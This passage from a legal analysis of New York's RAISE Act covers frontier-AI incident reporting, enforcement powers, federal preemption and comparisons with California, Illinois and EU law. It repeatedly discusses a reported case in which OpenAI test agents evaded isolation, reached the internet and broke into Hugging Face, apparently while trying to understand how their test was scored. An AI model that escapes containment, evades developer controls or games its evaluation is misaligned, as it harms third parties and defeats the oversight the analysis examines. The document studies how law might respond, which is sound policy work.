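In ordinary English, a risk materialises when the feared harm happens, so the second item seems to require more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Excluding an attack that killed forty people is an odd result. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised if the attack might have killed hundreds, even though it killed only forty. That would be a more sensible rule, but it depends on reading "materialization" broadly.

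The final Act is broader than the June bill in a few places. It requires every frontier developer to report, not only large ones. It lowers the casualty threshold from a hundred people to more than fifty. It also makes a loss of control that injures one person reportable without any evidence about catastrophic risk. The Act does not define "loss of control", so developers might disagree about whether the term covers, for example, a model misdirecting a warehouse robot.

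These additions mostly cover events in which someone is physically hurt. The state would often hear about those anyway from hospitals, the police or the news. The warning signs covered by the June bill were more valuable because a developer could otherwise have kept many of them to itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, as Narayan describes. The test was meant to measure their hacking skill, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained internet access and worked together on the attack.

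Neither version of the RAISE Act applied in July. If the June 2025 bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. Two of the four warning signs seem to fit, because the agents did something no user had asked for and OpenAI's controls failed badly. The other two fit less well. Losing control of agents is different from losing a model's weights, and OpenAI had authorised the test, though not the attack. The break-in itself would have counted as critical harm only if it had caused at least $1 billion in damage or a hundred serious casualties.

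The state would also have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A successful attack on a real company by agents acting without meaningful human intervention seems like good evidence. OpenAI could have replied that an experiment without safeguards shows little about the risk from its ordinary products. But the bill covered a developer's own use of a model as well as its release, and OpenAI was using the model itself.

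The final Act would have made the same event much harder to classify. Its items on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company would not normally cause. The item on catastrophic harm would probably require more than $1 billion in property damage, and section 1423 does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

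That leaves the item on deception, and each part of it is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but using a forbidden means of communication is not necessarily deceptive. Evidence that they had tried to hide the communication would help the state. OpenAI could point out that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. The state could answer that agents can deceive a developer to get around its controls even if their ultimate goal is something else.

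The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that undermines the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. It would have been harder to decide whether the event demonstrated *materially* increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control are both on the Act's list of dangerous conduct, but the state would have had to connect them to harm on a catastrophic scale. The case for reporting seems slightly stronger, though a company that wanted to avoid reporting could still have made respectable arguments against it.

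OpenAI might also have argued that the model had no link to New York, so the final Act did not cover it. The Act covers a public chatbot with users in Manhattan, but it might not cover an unreleased model that its developer built and ran entirely in other states. It would apply if researchers in a New York office had helped develop the model. This limit matters most for internal models, which outsiders know least about. The June bill had the same limit.

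The dates of the incident show how the reporting deadline might work. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. If the event had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 23 July at the latest to report it. The state could have argued for an earlier deadline if OpenAI employees had already seen strong evidence of what the agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and could also have reported it to the office as a member of the public.

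If OpenAI had decided the event was not reportable, the office might have learned of it from a summary of internal risks. Under the current guidance, the summary for that quarter would have been due by 30 October, 102 days after OpenAI identified its agents. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that testing a model is part of developing it, not "internal use", a term the Act does not define.

### Access to Australia's Medicare portal

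OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. New York's 72-hour reporting clock would probably not have started, because access to a health portal can expose private records without causing bodily injury or a billion dollars in damage. Unless a model had deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under the final Act. Under the June bill, the access could have been reportable if it resulted from a model acting unasked or from a serious failure of controls, and if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

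If the incident did qualify under the final Act, OpenAI would have had to report it to the DIGIT Office in New York within three days of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Act would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia unless lives were at imminent risk and an Australian authority was the appropriate one to warn. The office could have passed the report to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, but it would not have had to. No deadline of this kind limits how long a company can take to discover what happened.

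### Reporting under a federal standard

A federal standard could replace New York's incident reports. The office would first have to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard would have to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's reporting rules and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A standard that gave developers fifteen days to report would probably not be substantially equivalent, since New York gives them three.

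A developer would then declare to the office that it intended to follow the federal standard. As long as it met that standard, New York would treat it as complying with both the 72-hour and the 24-hour rules. The developer would have to send the office a copy of each incident report that the federal standard required, at the same time as it sent the report to the federal government. The office would therefore still receive some reports, but not of events that the federal definition left out.

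The developer could later withdraw its declaration. If Congress or an agency weakened the federal standard so that it no longer qualified, the office would have to revoke the designation, and developers would go back to reporting under New York's rules. The federal route covers only incident reports, so large frontier developers would still have to send summaries of internal risks.

Federal guidance is often voluntary, but a developer that declared it would follow designated guidance would violate New York law by falling short of it. A cautious company might prefer to keep the state's rules rather than make the federal guidance binding on itself.

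### Using the reports as evidence

An incident is not in itself a violation of the final Act, so an honest report filed on time does not by itself give the Attorney General grounds to sue. But the report can help her prove a different violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to suspend any model that deceives its monitoring system. If it reports such an incident on 3 May and customers can see that the model is still running on 10 May, the report and the framework together would be good evidence that the developer broke its promise.

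The summaries of internal risks may be even more useful for catching false statements. If a developer claims in its public transparency report that its tests found no attempts to evade monitoring, but describes three in its confidential summary for the same period, the office can see the contradiction without technical expertise. The Attorney General will see the summary only if the office refers it to her or she obtains it some other way.

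Some violations can be detected without a report, because anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework. The office will also notice when a quarterly summary does not arrive, though it may not know whether there was an assessment to summarise.

An unreported incident is much harder to detect. The developer decides whether an event qualifies, and if it decides not, it files nothing. The Act does not require it to record that decision or keep a list of near misses. National Law Review recommends documenting the conclusion, and a careful company will probably do so, but a company that expects a dispute may prefer not to create the evidence. The framework must describe how the developer identifies incidents, so if the developer promised there to keep such records, the state could enforce that promise.

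The Attorney General needs only a credible basis for her allegations to start a lawsuit. Once she has sued, she can generally demand relevant internal records through discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The reports should be enough to start a case over missing documents or obvious contradictions. But she will probably need a tip from an employee, a victim or a journalist to learn of concealed incidents and most cases in which a developer broke its own framework.

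### Should the reports be confidential?

Journalists will have trouble helping because the Act exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The exemption covers any incident report submitted to the office under section 1422, so it seems to include reports from the public too. It does not stop people who submit reports from publishing what they know.

The exemption for summaries of internal risks contains a drafting error. It covers reports made under section 1421, but developers submit the summaries under section 1422, so a newspaper could argue that the exemption does not apply to them. A court would probably reject that argument, because section 1421 does not require any such report and the exemption would then cover nothing. The Act also requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially and limit access to them.

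If a developer reports an incident in January 2027, the public may wait a year for the first anonymised annual report, and will then learn only that an incident happened, not what kind or where. The Act requires the office to send the report to the governor and certain legislators, but does not expressly require publication. The state presumably intends to publish the report, since it called it an "annual public report" in the announcement relayed by WRFA.

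The main argument for confidentiality is that it makes developers more candid. The Act asks for only a short statement, and a company that expects its statement to become public has good reason to keep it vague. If the report is confidential, the company's engineers can explain what failed and what they still do not understand. Confidentiality also keeps attackers from learning about a weakness before the developer has fixed it, and competitors from learning trade secrets. These are good reasons to withhold technical details, particularly in the first days after an incident.

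But the office can still send a report to the Attorney General, and nothing in the Act prevents her from using it in court. Lawyers will therefore edit incident reports carefully even if the public never sees them, and confidentiality may produce less candour than its supporters hope.

Secrecy also harms people outside the company. Another developer may have the same weakness and not know to look for it. Customers cannot decide whether to stop using a model, and voters cannot judge whether the office responded properly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and METR both published accounts, from which outsiders could learn far more than from an anonymised total. The Act allows developers to publish such accounts but does not require them to.

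Delaying publication would meet most of the security concerns. The office could keep a report confidential while the developer fixed the problem, then publish the developer's name and a plain description of what happened, without the technical details. The Act does not require this but may already allow it. The annual report can include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", and the requirement to anonymise appears only in the clause on incident information. Developers would object that naming them under the broader clause defeats the purpose of that requirement, and a court might well agree.

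Sharing the reports with other governments is easier because the Act expressly allows it. Narayan proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI safety reports. This could help another state notice if a developer had given it a different account of the same event. The reports would remain exempt from New York's public-records law, but another state might apply its own disclosure law to the copies it received.

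## Can the Attorney General go beyond the Act's own penalties, and what could a developer argue back?

Under section 1424 of the final Act, as published by the New York State Senate, the Act's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026) reproduces almost the same clause from the June 2025 bill, so the rewriting that removed the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions under the Act left this clause largely unchanged.

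A clause like this only preserves existing powers. To go beyond the penalties in section 1427, the Attorney General has to rely on a power in some other law.

### Court orders against repeated illegality

The Attorney General's broadest power is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which dates from 1956. It covers anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" or shows "persistent fraud or illegality" in business. Allen and Vacco (2024), the latter a former Attorney General, report in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact* that Attorney General James has used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies, among others.

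Under a version of the section quoted in a court decision on Leagle, the Attorney General can ask a judge for an order stopping the illegal acts or "enjoining the continuance of such business activity." The 1975 text, in a court exhibit on Trellis, also lets her seek restitution and apply on five days' notice.

The "repeated" and "persistent" standards are easier to meet than they sound. Under the section, conduct is repeated if someone commits a separate illegal act more than once, or if the conduct affects more than one person. Illegality is persistent if it continues. Two unreported incidents, or one framework left unpublished for months, might therefore be enough.

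Judges have read the section broadly. In *People v. World Interactive Gaming* (1999), a court ordered an online casino to stop taking bets from New Yorkers. The casino ran on computers in Antigua, but its parent company had a New York office. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), the Court of Appeals held that the Attorney General can get a permanent injunction by showing a reasonable likelihood that violations will continue, and that she can also ask for the defendants' profits.

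James's suit against Donald Trump over his company's financial statements shows how strong the power is and one limit on it. In *Trump's NY Civil Fraud Trial Spotlights Long-Criticized Law*, Kelley and Ahn (2024) expected the trial judge's judgment to cost Trump more than $450 million. In August 2025 an appeals court threw out the money award as an excessive fine but left the judge's orders against the business in place, and the case went to the Court of Appeals. The trial judge had also installed an independent monitor at the company before the trial began. A judge acting under section 63(12) might do the same at an AI developer, though the DIGIT Office cannot.

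The section also lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas before she sues. This would help with one of her main difficulties under the RAISE Act, since most evidence of a broken promise is in the developer's own records. If an engineer told her that a company had released a model before finishing the tests in its framework, she could demand the test results and question staff under oath.

The Attorney General needs a factual basis for a subpoena and must limit what she requests. In 2014 a judge cancelled a subpoena for records on Airbnb's hosts in New York because it was too broad, although he agreed there were grounds to investigate. The Attorney General at the time issued a narrower one, and Airbnb agreed within days to provide data.

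### Deception, unfairness and data security

Section 349 of the General Business Law has long banned "deceptive acts or practices" in business. An amendment signed in December 2025 added unfair and abusive practices, which only the Attorney General can pursue. Crowell & Moring lists this wider power among those her office can use against AI companies. She can seek an injunction, restitution and a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

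A developer might falsely tell New York customers that independent experts had tested its model. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation of Section 349, the maximum penalty for 10,000 customers would be $50 million, far above the RAISE Act's caps. The Court of Appeals held in *Goshen v. Mutual Life Insurance Company* (2002), a case brought by customers, that the deception must happen in New York. Section 349 is less useful against a developer that never publishes a framework, since that may violate the RAISE Act without deceiving anyone.

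The ban on unfair practices could reach further. A practice is unfair, roughly, if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. The Attorney General could argue that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards meets this test. The developer would answer that the Attorney General was trying to bring back the ban on "unreasonable risk" that the legislature had just repealed. That description is fair, though the unfairness test at least has a definition and a history in federal consumer law.

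The Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act, or SHIELD Act, requires businesses to maintain "reasonable safeguards" for New Yorkers' private information. Breaking that duty counts as a violation of section 349. Private information includes bank details and medical records, so a developer that carelessly lost its users' medical records could be liable, but not one that lost only its model's weights. These cases usually settle. For example, the supermarket chain Wegmans paid $400,000 in 2022 after leaving customers' details in poorly secured cloud storage.

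According to Mondaq, James's office also plans to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hacking. That law mostly covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so it is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to. The developer could argue that it never intended the break-in. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over such intrusions, and that states have generally relied on consumer protection law in AI cases.

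### Can a court stop breaches of the RAISE Act?

The state can argue that section 63(12) applies because a developer that keeps breaking a duty in the RAISE Act is acting illegally, and section 1424 preserves existing remedies for illegality. If a court agreed, it could order the developer to publish or follow its framework, and disobeying that order would be contempt of court.

This reading would matter most for the disclosure statement. Operating without a current one is illegal, so the Attorney General could ask a judge to stop a large frontier developer from operating its models in New York until it filed. The DIGIT Office can only charge the developer $1,000 a day. The Attorney General could also try to enforce duties that carry no penalty under section 1427, such as a smaller developer's duty to report incidents.

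The developer would reply that the legislature considered injunctions and rejected them. Both houses passed a bill with an injunction clause in June 2025, but the final Act instead provides capped penalties for four listed failures. The developer could add that the June clause would have been pointless if section 63(12) already allowed injunctions.

But the June clause would still have added to the state's power, because it allowed an injunction after a single violation, while Section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent ones. Dropping the clause could mean only that the state has to wait for a pattern of violations before it can get an injunction. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the clause was dropped, so a judge would have little evidence that legislators meant to remove every route to an injunction.

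The developer could also point to laws that mention section 63(12) by name. Under one article of the General Business Law (New York State Senate), a person who repeatedly violates the article "shall be deemed to have engaged in persistent fraud or illegality". The Arts and Cultural Affairs Law has a similar provision (New York State Senate, *Enjoining violations*), but the RAISE Act has none. This is decent evidence that the legislature knows how to link a law to section 63(12) when it wants to. Still, an explicit link is not essential, because the court in the casino case relied on federal gambling laws that do not mention section 63(12).

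A developer's best precedent is probably *People v. Grasso* (2008). The Attorney General had sued Richard Grasso, a former head of the New York Stock Exchange, over his pay. The law on non-profit corporations required proof of fault, and the Court of Appeals dismissed several claims that would have let the state win without that proof. A developer could argue that the Attorney General is again trying to avoid limits the legislature set. But the dismissed claims in *Grasso* had no basis in a statute, while section 63(12) is a statute and the RAISE Act expressly preserves other remedies.

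How well the *Grasso* argument works probably depends on what the state asks for. An order to publish a framework does not contradict section 1427, which deals only with money. But if a developer earned $300 million in profit from a model it released in breach of its framework, and the state could take all of it, the caps of $1 million and $3 million would barely limit what the developer paid. False statements raise a similar problem, because the RAISE Act excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith, while courts have found fraud under section 63(12) without proof of intent.

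A judge could reasonably order the developer to publish but refuse to make it give up its profits. No court has yet applied section 63(12) to the RAISE Act, so all of this is untested.

### The ASSET Unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. It belongs to her office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. Besides the RAISE Act, the unit will enforce other AI laws, including those on companion chatbots and synthetic performers in advertisements, and develop policy proposals. PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* reported that it will also help investigators elsewhere in the office assess risks such as digital scams.

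Legal 500 describes the Attorney General's AI team as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. In late November, the Attorney General was still looking for lawyers to staff it. On 17 September, Attorney General James had urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*).

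Because of the unit's place in the office, its lawyers will probably use the general laws alongside the RAISE Act. They can bring both kinds of claim in one lawsuit, so the claim for penalties continues even if a judge rejects the request for an injunction.

### Does federal policy override the Act?

A developer could also challenge the RAISE Act itself, for example by arguing preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law.

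President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the US Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Justice Department created the task force the following January. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the department planned to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal.

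These steps do not displace the RAISE Act. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts them with airline prices and vehicle emissions, where Congress limited the states by statute. A task force can only ask a court to act. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicts with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

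Even a federal statute on the same subject does not always block the Attorney General. In *People v. Applied Card Systems* (2008), the Court of Appeals let a suit over misleading credit card offers go ahead despite the federal Truth in Lending Act.

So far the federal government has gone to court over other states' AI laws. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued Colorado over a law that imposed duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, claiming the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reported. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled. In August the department supported xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with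 Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a suit against the RAISE Act.

It is hard to tell whether New York will be next. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2026), in *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, thought frontier safety laws might be less exposed than Colorado's, noting that a leaked draft of the executive order mentioned California's SB 53 but the final version did not. But in February the White House called a similar Utah bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). That bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

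Congress could settle the question, but it had not passed a comprehensive AI statute as of 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill closest to the RAISE Act's subject is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of the RAISE Act, although New York could argue that a law already enacted is not "new".

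The bill would preserve generally applicable law. If it passed in that form, the Attorney General could presumably still sue a developer for deceiving customers under section 349. But she could not use section 63(12) to enforce the RAISE Act's duties, because they would no longer bind anyone.

Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but with 56 senators they would need Republican votes to override a veto by Trump. Under the new version, New York would probably have to show that its law protects people better than the federal one. That could be difficult if the federal law required audits, because the RAISE Act does not.

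### Does the Act burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution also limits how far a state can burden trade with other states, even when Congress has not acted. In the Colorado case, xAI complained that the law applied to any AI system affecting a single Colorado resident, no matter where the company built or used it. A developer could make a similar argument against the RAISE Act, which covers models that operate only partly in New York. A developer can hardly write a safety framework for New Yorkers alone, so New York's rules would affect how it works everywhere.

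The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. A law that treats local and outside companies alike is generally valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The RAISE Act would probably pass this test, because writing a framework and filing reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

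If a New York judge issued an injunction ordering a developer to withdraw a model nationwide, the developer could argue much more convincingly that the state was regulating other states' commerce. The judge could avoid most of this problem by limiting the injunction to New York, as the Act's own scope suggests.

### Does the Act compel speech?

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. In November 2026, the internet trade group NetChoice used this protection to challenge a New York law that requires warning labels on social media. NetChoice said the law made platforms convey the state's "preferred message", Stempel reported in *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*. The RAISE Act is easier to defend than the label law, because each developer writes its own framework and the state prescribes only the topics.

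A lawsuit by X Corp. is a closer comparison. Spectrum News' *X Corp. challenging New York social media law in federal court* (2025) describes the company's challenge to a New York law that makes social media platforms disclose how they handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp. pointed to its earlier success against a similar California law. In that case, a federal appeals court found in 2024 that the state was probably forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

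An AI developer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as controversial, and that publishing a framework forces it to take a public position on how dangerous its models might become. New York would answer that a framework describes the company's own safety procedures. Courts are more willing to uphold laws that require companies to disclose facts about their own products, at least when the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement is not too burdensome.

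The objection is stronger against some duties than others. A model's release date is plainly a fact. An incident report goes to a regulator in confidence, so it is hard to portray as forced public speech. The framework is easier to challenge, because the developer must explain which capabilities it would treat as potentially catastrophic and what it would do about them.

If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the rest of the Act could survive under a clause in S8828 that keeps the Act's valid parts in force. A large frontier developer might then still have to write a framework and follow it, although the public could not read it. To check these frameworks, the DIGIT Office would need a rule requiring developers to submit them.

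A developer could raise any of these arguments before the state tries to enforce the Act, or as a defence once the Attorney General has sued. OpenAI and Anthropic would find a challenge awkward because both publicly supported the final deal. xAI seems a more likely challenger after its suits in Colorado and Minnesota. The Justice Department could also bring a case, even if every developer preferred to comply.

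## How do California, Illinois and the European Union punish the same failures?

A large developer that breaks its framework or hides an incident in New York will often violate other laws too, because it sells the same models elsewhere. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template. The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines and lets its enforcer examine a model and order it off the market.

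| | New York | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General, in court; DIGIT Office for filings and fees | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General | European Commission, which imposes fines itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
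| Does the cap rise with repetition? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does the cap rise with revenue? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can the enforcer inspect? | Not under the Act | Not under SB 53 | Apparently not, but outside auditors will from 2028 | Yes |
| Can it keep a model off the market? | Not under the Act | Not under SB 53 | Apparently not under the Act | Yes |

### California and the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

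California's penalty clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers the same four failures as New York's section 1427. Only the Attorney General can sue. The cap is $1 million for each violation, including later ones, so five violations would cost a developer at most $5 million in California. In New York they could cost $13 million if later violations count as "subsequent" without an earlier judgment.

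SB 53 could have given the state better evidence through independent audits. An earlier version required them from 2030, but amendments meant to address opponents' concerns removed the requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model launch that OpenAI had treated as a High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

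The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

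OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said it needed the extra safeguards only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

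Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

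The dispute is unresolved. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that it had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex or sought penalties under SB 53 from anyone.

If the case had gone to court, much would have depended on whether a developer may interpret its own unclear promise. OpenAI's best argument is that it published its interpretation with the model, before anyone accused it. But SB 53, like New York's law, has a procedure for changing a framework, which includes publishing a justification. If a developer could reinterpret its framework in a safety report on release day, it would have little need for that procedure, and its promises would be worth much less. A judge would therefore have good reason to read the framework as an outsider would have read it before the release.

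The penalty would have been modest because the statute caps each violation at $1 million. The statute mentions severity but not duration, although Nolan wrote that fines could run into millions depending on both. One missing set of safeguards looks like one violation, and a misleading claim of compliance could have been another, for a maximum of $2 million.

The same critics raised the framework again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the criteria for Critical, the level above High, and that the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. If he is right, OpenAI may have violated its framework without releasing anything.

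### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, seemingly under laws older and more general than SB 53. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance and that the company violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second claim could involve SB 53 indirectly, because California courts can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice.

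Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also claims that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

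The general laws have advantages for the state over SB 53. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also does not have to show that the break-in was a reportable incident under SB 53, which would be difficult for the same reasons as in New York. The Unfair Competition Law's civil penalty, however, is at most $2,500 per violation, so a court would have to find more than 400 violations before the total exceeded SB 53's cap for one breach. The orders and the loss of profits are therefore probably a bigger threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

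Bonta had also served an investigative subpoena in September, but his office said OpenAI still had not answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face break-in fairly well. Engadget does not mention any request for larger fines.

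### Illinois and its outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. A developer that does not file its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor.

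Illinois gets incident reports to its Attorney General faster. A frontier developer there has seventy-two hours to report a critical safety incident to both the Attorney General and a state agency, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In New York, the report goes only to the DIGIT Office. California gives developers fifteen days to report.

The more important difference is that, from 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

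Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. The developer releases twelve models in a year and reports that the laboratory tested them all. Officials in New York could compare the framework with the transparency reports, but they would find no discrepancy because the developer wrote both. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare the laboratory's test dates with the release dates. If three tests came after release, the Attorney General would have evidence of three breaches, with dates, before filing a lawsuit, and probably of three false statements as well.

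Without an audit, New York's attorney general would probably need a tip or enough suspicion to justify a subpoena, so audits help most with violations that leave no public trace.

Audits have limits as evidence. An auditor who checks compliance with a framework can do little about a framework that promises very little. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A careless auditor could make enforcement harder, because the developer would show a judge the clean report.

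New York may benefit from the Illinois audits without passing its own audit law. Large developers will probably use one framework for all three states, so New York can also punish a broken promise that an Illinois audit finds. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says that the Illinois bill includes rules on publishing audit results. New York's Attorney General could read what developers must publish and ask the Illinois Attorney General for the rest, though Illinois might not be allowed to share it.

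### The European Union's fines and its power over models

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The law firm Freshfields notes that only the Commission has this power and that it acts through its AI Office. The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

Under European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual turnover *R*, the maximum is

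max(0.03 × *R*, €15 million).

The two amounts are equal when *R* is €500 million. Above that, the cap rises with the company's revenue, much as the caps in the March print of the RAISE bill rose with training costs.

The Commission can impose these fines without asking a court first, but it must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. New York's section 1427 does not require intent or negligence for penalties for filing a late report or failing to follow a framework.

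Refusing to cooperate can also lead to a fine. The grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include failing to provide requested documents, giving misleading answers and denying the Commission access to a model. A case could escalate roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
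3. It discusses a remedy with the developer and can make the developer's commitments binding.
4. It requests specific measures. These can include restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.
5. It fines a developer that does not comply with the request.

This is much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than anything in the three state laws. The word "request" in the fourth step is misleading, because a developer that declines can be fined. But a developer willing to pay the fine could in principle keep selling the model, at least for a time.

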